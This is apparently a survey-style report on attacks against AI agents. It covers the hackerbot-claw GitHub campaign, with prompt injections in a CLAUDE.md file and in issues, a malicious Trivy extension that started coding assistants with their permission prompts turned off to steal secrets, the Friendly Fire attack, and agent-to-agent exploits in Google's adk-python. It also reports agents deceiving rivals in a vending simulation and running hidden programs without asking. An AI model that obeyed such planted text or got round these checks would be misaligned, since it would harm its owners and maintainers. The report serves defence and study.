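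Raising the rival's price also helps to distinguish the causes. A biased agent still weighs price, so it switches to the honest shop once the rival's price is high enough. An agent that obeys the instruction keeps buying from the rival up to its spending limit. It may also buy the wrong product. If the rival's headphones had lacked a feature the owner needed, fit would have been 0 and the owner would have lost the full $160.

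Agents behave differently from run to run, so each step needs many repetitions. The order of the steps also affects the result. If the better bargainer would also have ignored the hidden instruction and the persuasive sentence, replacing the agent first would have saved the whole $60 and made weak bargaining look like the only cause.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A stronger model or a fixed price helps a weak bargainer. A marketplace could reduce the first-offer bias by collecting offers and delivering them together, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. The surest protection against a planted instruction is a spending limit that the payment system enforces, which holds even if the agent follows the instruction.

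### Where hard bargaining ends and an attack begins

On a narrow definition, a seller attacks a buyer's agent only by taking over its decision, for example with a planted instruction. Under this definition, anything else is trade or, at worst, ordinary fraud. Bargaining depends on each side being free to hide its limit and ask for more than it expects to get. A definition based on the buyer's loss would make the Opus agents in Project Deal attackers because they got better prices, even though they were trading in a friendly market among colleagues. The narrow definition is also easier to apply, because a researcher can check whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction, while there is often no agreement on what the buyer should have paid.

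A wide definition of an attack covers any input that a seller chooses because it makes the agent act against its owner's interests. The best argument for this definition is the Go program that beat KataGo, which made only legal moves and gave no instructions but plainly exploited a fault. A seller that replies instantly because a certain model always takes the first offer is doing much the same.

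The narrow definition also separates orders from false information, though an attack can use both. The strong injection in Magentic Marketplace combined an order to avoid competitors with a made-up report of a disease outbreak at one of them. A filter could delete the order, but an agent that believed the report would still avoid that competitor.

A better test for an attack is whether the seller's message fails to give the agent a reason that its owner would accept on learning all the facts. Under this test, invented awards and planted instructions are attacks, but a lower price or a refusal to go below a certain price is not, even if the agent handles it badly. The test covers lies that cost customers money, which the narrow definition leaves out, without counting every loss as an attack, as the wide one may.

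This test leaves some hard cases. Owners who haggle expect some bluffing about price limits, so they might accept it from a seller's agent. The claim "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is true, but it sways the agent without giving it new information. Most of the bargaining agents scored close to 1 on the honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The two definitions disagree about such statements.

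Intent also does not settle whether these cases count as attacks. One successful entrant in the negotiation competition, "Therapist 2.0", had written instructions from its designer to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. An agent trained only for profit could learn the same behaviour without being told to.

The victim of an attack may not deserve much sympathy. Inc. Russia reported on a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. This was an attack by the wide definition, since a false promise led the other agents to lose money for their owners. But the rivals had agreed to fix prices, and customers paid less because Sol broke the agreement.

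## An autonomous bot that tried to turn an AI code reviewer, 2026

Maintainers of open-source software also have to read messages from strangers, because anyone may send them a contribution. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an outsider copies a project's repository (its store of files), changes the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a system of automated workflows, to test, label or review contributions, and some of these workflows pass the contribution to an AI agent. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that more than 10,000 public workflows use Anthropic's component for running its coding agent, Claude Code.

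In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking such workflows. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Its profile said that it had an index of 47 kinds of vulnerability, scanned public repositories for them and tried out an exploit where it found one. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March. The account spent its first days setting up its profile, and the attacks began on 27 February. These are the eight targets that security companies have named:

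| Date | Repository | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| 27 February | DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Command hidden in a file name | Code ran |
| 27 February | DataDog/datadog-agent | Prompt injection in two issues | Claude refused |
| 28 February | aquasecurity/trivy | Altered build file | Code ran, and the attacker took over the repository |
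| 28 February | ambient-code/platform | Prompt injection in a guidance file | Claude refused |
| 28 February | avelino/awesome-go | Altered checking script | Code ran and sent out an access token |
| 28 February | project-akri/akri | Altered version script | Code ran |
| 2 March | RustPython/RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Command started but failed |

### Ordinary flaws in the workflows

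The successful attacks exploited mistakes in how projects had set up their GitHub workflows and did not depend on fooling an AI. GitHub normally gives a workflow few permissions when it handles an outsider's pull request. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead gives it the project's own permissions, often including secret access tokens. This is safe if the workflow only adds a label, but at awesome-go and Trivy it also downloaded the outsider's files and ran some of them. Akri made a similar mistake with a workflow that any GitHub user could start by posting a comment.

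The workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and RustPython pasted a branch name or file name into a command, so a command placed in the name could run, as in SQL injection. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, lists the standard remedies for both kinds of flaw.

Reports differ on how many targets the bot breached. Sharma's article gives three figures: at least four of seven, at least six, and five of seven. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five of seven. In *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), an analysis for the company Pillar Security, Eilon Cohen confirms three of six.

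Much of the difference comes from doubtful cases. The attacker's code certainly ran at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, and Datadog later confirmed a fourth breach. The main evidence that it ran at Microsoft is a step that took more than two and a half minutes instead of milliseconds. At RustPython, the hidden command started, but a decoding error stopped it before it could download anything. The total is four, five or six, depending on whether one counts Microsoft and RustPython.

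Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the most. The attacker stole an access token, made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious editor extension. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that Aqua replaced some but not all of its credentials after the breach. On 19 March an attacker published a version of Trivy with a backdoor, and BoostSecurity considers it highly likely, in *20 Days Later*, that the attacker used the stolen token.

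### Two attempts on Claude as a code reviewer

The ambient-code/platform project used Claude Code to review pull requests. When Claude Code starts work in a repository, it loads CLAUDE.md, a file where the maintainers describe the project and how they want the agent to work. The agent treats this file as trusted guidance, so an attacker who controls it has some of the maintainers' authority over the agent.

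Early on 28 February, the bot opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of CLAUDE.md with its own instructions. In a friendly, casual tone, it told the reviewer to add a notice to the project's front page, save that change to the repository, and post a comment saying the pull request was approved and ready to merge. The workflow downloaded the bot's version of the files and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md as the project's master instructions.

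The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed none of the instructions and began its review by warning that the file contained a prompt injection. Twelve minutes later, the bot opened a second pull request with a subtler version that presented the instructions as the project's normal review guidelines.

Claude refused again. The workflow's settings hid the model's reasoning from the main log, but a job summary included it. Claude had loaded the altered file along with five legitimate guidance files, then read the pull request's list of changes. That list probably helped, since it showed that the "trusted" guidance came from the contributor. Claude wrote, "I will not follow those instructions. I'll post an honest review instead." According to Sharma, this review took 89 seconds, used 14 tool calls and cost $0.39.

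### How the attack reached the reviewer, and what would have limited it

Four unsafe settings exposed the reviewer to this attack:

- The workflow used `pull_request_target`, so it ran with access to the project's secrets.
- It accepted requests from every GitHub user. The software printed a security warning about this setting and then continued.
- It loaded the contributor's copy of the files, including CLAUDE.md, instead of the project's own.
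- It had permission to change the contents of the repository.

Sharma found no official example from Anthropic that combines these settings, and Anthropic's documentation warns against opening the reviewer to all users.

A fifth setting was much safer because it limited Claude to four commands, which let it view a pull request, see the changes, list issues and post a comment. Claude could not write files or save changes to the repository, so the first two of the bot's instructions would have failed even if Claude had tried to follow them.

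Claude could, however, have posted the false approval, because it was allowed to post comments. A maintainer who trusted the comment might have merged the pull request. As Claude pointed out in its review, every later Claude Code session in the project would then have loaded the planted instructions, possibly with permission to change files.

Other projects have the same weakness. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested eleven kinds of attack on real GitHub workflows that used agents from four AI providers. The most serious problem it found was the one the bot had used, in which the workflow loads a guidance file from an unapproved contribution and the agent treats the file as coming from its operator. Two such attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. Cohen recommends that review tools load their guidance only from the project's approved files.

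### The attempt at Datadog

The bot had tried to manipulate Claude a day earlier, at the software company Datadog. In the datadog-agent repository, Claude reads new issues (bug reports and requests) and assigns each to a team. On the morning of 27 February, the bot opened two issues about 14 minutes apart, both containing instructions for Claude.

In the first attempt, hackerbot-claw told Claude to put the bot's label on every open issue. In the second, it told Claude to add the bot to the file that lists who is responsible for which code, though this would have given the bot no access because the name did not belong to a valid user. Both times, it also asked for a short, fun story about itself. The wording referred to a warning in Claude's instructions, so the attacker knew about some of the defences.

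Claude identified both texts as attacks and continued with its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues add that even if Claude had followed the instructions, it could not have reached sensitive secrets, opened pull requests or inserted code into the repository.

Two hours earlier, Datadog's permission limits had contained a real breach in its datadog-iac-scanner repository. A separate AI system that Datadog uses to detect malicious contributions raised an alarm 33 seconds after the bot's first pull request. By then the bot's command had already run, though it failed. A second attempt succeeded, and the attacker added a new branch with a harmless change. Company-wide rules prevented changes to the main branch and release tags, and the workflow held no critical secrets.

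### The extension that started developers' own assistants

The malicious Trivy extension targeted AI assistants on developers' computers. Someone used credentials stolen from Aqua to publish it on OpenVSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, lists only version 1.8.12, but GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) also lists 1.8.13 as malicious.

Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding assistants in the background (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro), using options meant to turn off their permission requests. Version 1.8.12 gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words, disguised as a legal investigation, with instructions to collect passwords, keys and other private data and send them out through every available channel. The prompt described refusal as obstruction. Version 1.8.13 used a shorter prompt, with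 instructions to upload a report to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account, where the traffic would look normal.

Robert reports in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* that the two versions were available for about 34 hours. Researchers have found no public repository of the kind the second prompt requested, and there are no confirmed victims. Nobody has published the number of installations, so the lack of confirmed victims does not show that the assistants refused. Cohen thinks the assistants' permission systems may have interfered, or the options may not have worked as intended.

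In ambient-code/platform, the project's owner had decided which commands Claude could run. In this attack, the attacker's software started the assistants and also tried to set their permissions. Limits set inside an assistant offer little protection if the attacker's program can restart the assistant without those limits.

### How autonomous was the bot?

Robinson's advisory calls the campaign autonomous. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes a fully autonomous system, probably built by a professional security tester. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, the personal-agent software that Zhang and colleagues attacked in their worm study. The claim that the model was Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the account itself.

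The activity was certainly automated. In one case, the bot uploaded its first change just 11 seconds after copying a repository. At awesome-go, it went from a test that proved its code would run to a version that stole the access token in 11 minutes. But speed alone does not prove that an AI was making the decisions, since a simple script can upload prepared files just as quickly.

Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. Someone had manually started ten of the 69 recorded runs of the profile's update workflow, in four separate sessions. Soon after the Trivy breach, the profile began updating every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which made the account less conspicuous. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and the types of attack, while a language model wrote the attack code and opened the pull requests. This explanation fits the evidence better than full autonomy,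 but it is an inference from public traces.

Another account, MegaGame10418, opened a malicious pull request at Trivy about five hours before the bot's first attack anywhere. Robert reproduces a timeline that a Trivy maintainer compiled from audit logs, which shows the stolen token in use by midday on 27 February. The bot opened its own pull request at Trivy 15 hours later. The maintainer believes the same attacker controlled both accounts. If so, the theft behind the worst damage happened before the self-described AI agent reached Trivy, and a person may have carried it out.

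The only evidence outsiders have about hackerbot-claw is the account's description of itself and what it left on GitHub. The evidence is more direct in a later case, which Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed themselves and Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*.

InfoQ calls the attempt to turn the code reviewer the first documented AI-on-AI attack. That description is accurate even if a person was directing the bot, but not if a person wrote the instructions and an ordinary script uploaded them. Cohen concluded that a model generated the attacks, which makes the script scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out.

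### What four refusals show

Datadog's permission rules kept a successful attack away from the main code, which Sharma overlooks in concluding that Claude's detection of the injections was the only defence that worked. Claude's refusals are still a good result, especially in ambient-code/platform, where the workflow had presented the planted text as trusted guidance.

Four refusals are too few to show how reliable a model is. Hamsen and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's own tests for the chance *P* that an attacker succeeds at least once in *K* attempts. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts gives the chance of success per attempt,

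*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*K*)

and the chance that the model refuses four attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴.

| Model | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Implied chance per attempt | Chance of four refusals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% | 0.24% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% | 0.52% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% | 8.4% | 70% |

Even Haiku 4.5, by far the weakest of the three, would refuse all four attempts about 70% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, and the table does not include Sonnet 4.6. But the calculation shows that a model can easily pass such a small test and still be unsafe against an attacker who keeps trying.

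The bot's instructions were also easy to recognise because they had nothing to do with the jobs of the systems it targeted. It told a code reviewer to deface the project's front page and a system that sorts bug reports to write a story about a bot. A more careful attacker would ask for something that looked like part of the job.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, published an attack of this kind called "Friendly Fire". They modified a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, so that its documentation recommended a security checker included with the code. The checker looked routine but started a hidden program that the researchers had disguised as harmless. When the researchers asked coding agents to test the library's security, the agents inspected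 these files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user.

The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf had written it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both answered no.

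Sonnet 4.6 is the model that refused the bot in ambient-code/platform. The bot seems to have failed where Friendly Fire succeeded mainly because of what each attacker wanted the model to do. The bot's instructions conflicted with the reviewer's task, while running a security checker, as Friendly Fire requested, is a normal part of testing security. The bot's use of a trusted guidance file does not explain the refusal, since a variant of Friendly Fire that used CLAUDE.md also succeeded.

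Milanov and Khlaaf's test shows that the attack is possible in a realistic set-up. They say it succeeded numerous times but give no success rate, so the test cannot show how often an agent would resist. It also doesn't show how many users are at risk. The agents were running in modes that let them approve their own commands, with a classifier to stop risky ones, and users have to turn these modes on, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. Nobody has reported a real attack of this type.

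The researchers told both companies about the attack, though it falls outside the companies' formal policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

### Resistance in the model or limits on permissions

The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix this weakness in the model itself. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. One attack on four models cannot show that every future model will be vulnerable, but the proof about models that process instructions and data together supports the weaker claim that training alone will not stop every attack.

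A model also cannot just refuse every instruction it finds in a repository, because many are legitimate. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI systems. It counted 43 attacks, 44% of which were attempts to steal the agent's secrets. It also counted 345 defensive texts, many of which were requests for agents to identify themselves, and 374 texts for purposes such as setting the language of a review. The model has to judge what each instruction is for, and Friendly Fire succeeded by making a harmful action look useful.

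Permissions do not depend on that judgement. The reviewer in ambient-code/platform could not have run the hidden program in Friendly Fire, however convincing the documentation was, but it could not have run a genuine security test either. An agent that has to run code can do so in a sandbox, but this is not a complete solution, since researchers found flaws in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. The AI Now Institute doubts that asking a person to approve each command would help much, because people stop paying attention after many requests.

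Hamsen and colleagues recommend using recent models and limiting what they can do. A workflow should give the agent only the tools and files it needs, keep secrets out of the step where it runs, and check its output before using it. Checking the output matters because an agent with harmless tools can still pass on an attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted components, describes workflows in which an attacker influences the model's answer and a later script acts on it. The output can also go to another agent with wider permissions, as in a flaw researchers found in a Google repository.

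## A public agent that could set off a privileged one

An agent with few permissions can still do harm if its output triggers an agent with more permissions. The underlying problem is older than language models. In June 2026, the company Pillar Security told Google that an outsider could exploit it in one of Google's public repositories.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place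 for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

Hardy could not blame any particular line of code. The code that wrote the notes had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and the staff and could not indicate which it was using for a given file.

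The engineers first added a way to switch between the two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a file and also carries the right to use it. A customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it.

An agent that reads strangers' text while holding its owner's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. But the compiler's customer could only supply a file name, while a stranger may be able to give an agent a whole new task. The agent can then hand that task to another agent with different permissions. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which an instruction or permission passes from agent to agent until it has effects outside its original purpose.

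### Do agents trust each other more than they trust people?

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked teams of agents built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In a typical team, a coordinator assigns work to agents that read files, browse the web, write code and run it.

The attack starts when the user asks the team to open a web page or file that contains a fake error message. According to the message, the only way to see the content is to run it as a program. The reading agent reports the error to the coordinator, which looks for another way to finish the job and tells the code-running agent to run the file. This gives the attacker control of the computer. The reading agent is a confused deputy because it passes the attacker's request to the coordinator as its own status report.

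The researchers ran each combination of team, model, error message and user request ten times. They also directly asked the teams to run malicious code. The table compares these direct requests with the attack through a web page.

| Model | Direct request: refused | Direct request: code ran | Web page attack: code ran, by team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58% to 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43% to 100% |
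| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2% to 60% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web page attack, depending on the team design. They appear to have swapped AutoGen's average for web pages with its average for local files, because the rates for individual models imply that the highest average should be about 77%. Standard prompt injections from earlier work succeeded at most 1% of the time.

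One agent's refusal did not always stop the team. In one run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it.

The study shows that a model's refusal of a direct request does not protect a team of agents built on that model. It is weaker evidence about the role of trust between agents. The researchers compared an attack designed for these teams with three general-purpose injections, but they did not test the fake error message on a single agent with the same tools. The message might have worked there too.

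Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They gave 18 models access to a command line and tried to get each to install a program that would let an attacker control the machine. The request came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. They used six prompts with up to three tries each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any try succeeded.

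| Source of the request | Models with at least one success | Share of model and prompt combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 74% |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | Just under 60% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 82% |

The last column, counted from the study's detailed results, shows a much smaller difference between users and agents than the headline figure of 100% might suggest. Most of the increase came from models that had resisted the user. Llama 4 obeyed none of the six prompts from a user but four from an agent, and Claude 4 Opus went from two to five. Some models that had obeyed the user every time, such as Llama 3.3, obeyed an agent slightly less often.

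Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents. They describe trust between agents as the only difference, but the wording differed too. The user's prompts surrounded the command with pushy text, such as orders not to ask for confirmation, while the second agent received the bare command. A model might refuse the pushy version because it looks like an attack, whoever sends it. The second agent was also instructed to expect requests from other agents. A fairer test would send the same bare command once in a user's name and once in an agent's. Neither study did this, and all the models they used are now old.

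### Two tiers of agents in Google's repository

The adk-python repository holds Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, which developers use to build agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), Pillar's report on the flaw, describes two tiers of agents that helped maintain the repository. The public agents read new pull requests and issues from anyone. The privileged agents had more authority and were meant only for trusted people. They started when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a specific command in a comment.

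The public agents posted their comments through adk-bot, an ordinary GitHub user account rather than a registered bot. It had collaborator status and a personal access token, a long-lived credential that lets software act as that user. If an outsider could get a public agent to include the command in its comment, GitHub would record a collaborator as the author and the privileged agent would start. The Hacker News points out that the check covered who had posted the command, but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

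Lisichkin found two ways to exploit this. The first began with an agent that sorted pull requests and could only read them, add labels and post comments, so taking it over seemed almost harmless. The agent initially ignored planted instructions because its own told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then presented the command as a routine step for a pull request that met the guidelines, and the agent posted it.

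The privileged agent could run any command on the temporary machine hosting it, because nobody had restricted its tools. An attacker could use the agent to steal a temporary token that allowed changes to issues and pull requests, but not to code. With that token, the attacker could rewrite maintainers' comments, dismiss requests for review and post approvals in the name of GitHub's automation account.

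Lisichkin combined these powers in a scenario with two pull requests. The attacker first earns trust with genuine contributions, then submits a pull request containing malicious code and waits for a maintainer to assign a reviewer. A second pull request contains instructions that hijack the agent, which then uses its token to alter the first. The agent changes the maintainer's comment into a request for an automated review, adds an approval and removes the request for a human reviewer. The next maintainer to look at the malicious code sees a false record that it was reviewed.

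The second path used agents that Google added shortly after Lisichkin's first discovery. One analysed new issues from outsiders, and another wrote a fix when a collaborator requested it. Since the analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, an outsider could get it to request a fix by planting text in an issue. The fixing agent could run only Git and GitHub's command-line tool, but Git can start other programs, and nothing restricted which files the agent could write. An attacker could therefore run any code on the machine and collect the credentials stored there.

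| | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Google | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Public agent | Sorted pull requests | Analysed issues |
| Privileged agent | Carried out maintainers' requests and reviewed code | Wrote code to fix issues |
| Credentials within reach | A temporary token for issues and pull requests | The bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud key |
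| Main danger | A false record of review | Theft of the credentials |
| Remaining barrier | A maintainer had to merge the change | Google imported and reviewed code internally |

### What Pillar demonstrated, and where

Lisichkin carried out the first attack in a test copy, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot, and the public agent set off the privileged one there. He also used test accounts to produce the false review record.

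Lisichkin does not report running the whole attack on Google's live repository, but evidence from there supports separate parts of it. Another researcher had already got the pull request agent to post planted text. The bot's comments showed that it had collaborator status. On one real pull request, GitHub's automation account had approved changes after a collaborator asked for an automated review. Together, these findings make it likely that the full attack would have worked on the live repository.

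A video shows the whole second path, from a planted issue to the theft of the bot's token. The Hacker News asked Pillar which environment it had used, but had not received an answer by the time the article was published. The bot opened a pull request on the live repository on 4 June, so the fixing agent was certainly active there.

The damage an attacker could have done with the stolen credentials is also unclear. The token's exact permissions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could have changed the main code directly. Google told Pillar that the Cloud key gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. Google did not disclose any wider permissions.

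The flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the package that developers download. Nobody has reported a real attack through either path or a compromised release of the kit. Even so, an entry in the OECD's AI monitor, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard. The entry names no victim, and an AI system wrote the explanation for the classification.

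### Google's response

Google accepted the first report on 3 June and later strengthened the repository's protections. On 9 July it declined to pay a reward because a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change, and its reward programme excludes supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention instead.

Google was right that the attack could not put code into the project by itself, and the need for a human decision makes the flaw less severe. But the false review record targets the maintainer Google was relying on to make that decision. A maintainer who rereads the code may notice the attack, but one who trusts the record will probably merge the code.

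Google responded to the second report by deleting three workflows in a change dated 9 June. According to The Hacker News, Google wrote in its note on the change that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad credentials. Google later lowered its assessment of the impact because of the internal review step. On 21 July it confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but it had not decided on a reward when Pillar published its report on 3 August.

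On 2 July, Lisichkin noted that the bot's token still had broad permissions. Deleting the workflows closed the known path, but a new workflow using the same token could have opened another.

### Was this the first real-world case?

Lisichkin's report describes the flaw as the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON security conference, more cautiously describes it as "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" towards a possible supply-chain compromise.

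The poster's wording fits the evidence better. The vulnerable agents were in production, but the attack on the first path took place in a test copy. More than three months earlier, hackerbot-claw had tried and failed to manipulate AI reviewers on live repositories, which would make it the earlier case if failed attempts count. Pillar may still have published the first case in which a public agent in a production repository could set off a more privileged one.

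### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, news outlets reported related findings by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. The findings concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted for discussion as an internet standard, points out that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements.

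Mohiuddin calls the attack "protocol pivoting". The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as entering through one protocol, exploiting the trust between protocols and gaining abilities available only through another. Its three examples combine MCP with A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents. In the first, the attacker enters through an MCP tool and gains privileges because agents connected by A2A trust each other. In the second, the attacker impersonates an agent on A2A to gain access to MCP tools. In the third, a prompt injection arrives through one protocol and affects behaviour in the other. The preprint argues that existing defences fail because the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone.

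The news reports link the findings to systems at Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and government bodies in France and the United States. They describe only a few flaws in detail. The most serious, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, was in Google's tool for connecting agents to databases. Infobae reports that an attacker could change a parameter to make the tool send requests to an internal service. The tool followed redirects without properly checking where they led. Google fixed this by restricting the addresses the tool could contact. Rapid7 has also fixed a flaw in one of its tools, rated 2.7.

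The database tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its own access to the internal network for an outsider. But neither the flaw nor the fix depended on a second agent, so the published details do not show that protocol pivoting, as the preprint defines it, has worked against a real company.

### New class of attack, or ordinary prompt injection?

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. That classification also fits the adk-python case, which also began with planted text that an agent obeyed.

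Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) take the opposite view in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, listing 193 threats that they consider qualitatively different from those facing a single model. But they used an AI model to generate the initial list and told it to explain why each threat was different. An expert then removed items that seemed too similar to known risks. The list shows what such threats might look like, but the method assumed that they were different.

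The test that Yang and colleagues propose is more useful here. It checks whether the harm remains without the relation between the agents.

| Finding | Without the other agent | Likely kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| First path in adk-python | The public agent can only read, comment and label | Composition-induced |
| Second path in adk-python | The public agent already holds the same credentials | Probably inherited |
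| Lupinacci and colleagues | 74% of prompts from a user work, compared with about 82% from an agent | Amplified, if the wording does not explain the difference |
| Triedman and colleagues | Not tested with a single agent | Unknown |
| Google's database tool | The tool still follows unsafe redirects | Inherited |

On the first path, the public agent could not steal the token and an outsider could not start the privileged agent, so the harm required both agents. If adk-bot's comments could not have started the privileged agent, the attacker would have gained only some misleading comments and labels.

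The second path looks similar, but the public agent may have been enough by itself. The Hacker News reports that the public agent's workflow received the bot's token, the API key and the Cloud key, which the fixing agent also had. Both workflows ran the same Google coding agent, so an attacker could probably have used the weak command restriction to steal the credentials from the public agent. Pillar did not publish a comparison of the two agents.

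None of the findings is structurally multi-agent, since none concerns a property that only a group can have.

Vervier's objection is therefore right about how these attacks begin, and it covers the database tool and probably the second path almost completely. But it leaves out an important part of the first path, where the privileged agent received a command from an account it was supposed to obey. A filter for suspicious instructions from outsiders might not have flagged that command, so the maintainers also needed to correct the rule for who could start the agent.

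The maintainers could have made that mistake without AI. If they had replaced the public agent with a simple script that copied each issue's title into a comment by adk-bot, an outsider could have started the privileged agent by putting the command in the title. Reviewers might have spotted the danger in such a script, because the code would show outsiders' text going straight into the comment. No line of code shows that connection when the text passes through a language model. The first path is best described as a confused deputy that an attacker reaches through prompt injection, and both problems were already known.

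The case for a new class is stronger when the attacker controls an agent that can hold a conversation. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, points out that such an agent can build false trust and change its approach over many messages, whereas a planted document allows only one attempt. The adk-python attack needed only one planted text, so it isn't evidence about this kind of threat.

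### Identities, permissions and approvals

Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with few permissions instead of running it through a human user's account. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, the check would have rejected its comments, closing both paths between the agents. This change is easy to make, but it stops working if maintainers later add the public agent to the list of accounts that may give commands. They may be tempted to add it so that their agents can hand work to each other.

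Narrow permissions limit the damage when an attack gets through. Lupinacci and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing full command-line access with a tool meant only to check network connections. All three models ignored the malicious command when the request came from another agent, taking only the network address from the request. They passed the command to the tool, which ran it, when the request came from a user or a document.

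The researchers then tried a file-search tool that can also run other programs, and the attack through another agent again succeeded on all three models. Google's fixing agent had the same weakness. A short list of permitted programs provides little protection if one of them can start any other program. Lupinacci and colleagues propose having a separate, conventional program analyse every tool call before it runs.

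Both reports on Mohiuddin's work advise treating instructions from other agents as potentially malicious, even inside a company. This is difficult to follow literally, since agents that rejected all such instructions could not work as a team. Triedman and colleagues also note that much of a team's value comes from its ability to try another approach when something fails, which their fake error messages exploited. A more practical rule is to let agents exchange information freely but require separate approval for dangerous actions.

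That approval must be something an agent cannot produce by writing text. A comment is not enough, even if only trusted accounts can post it, because an agent may control one of them. A maintainer could instead sign the request with a key on a separate device. The signature should cover only one task and one version of the code, so that nobody can reuse it for anything else.

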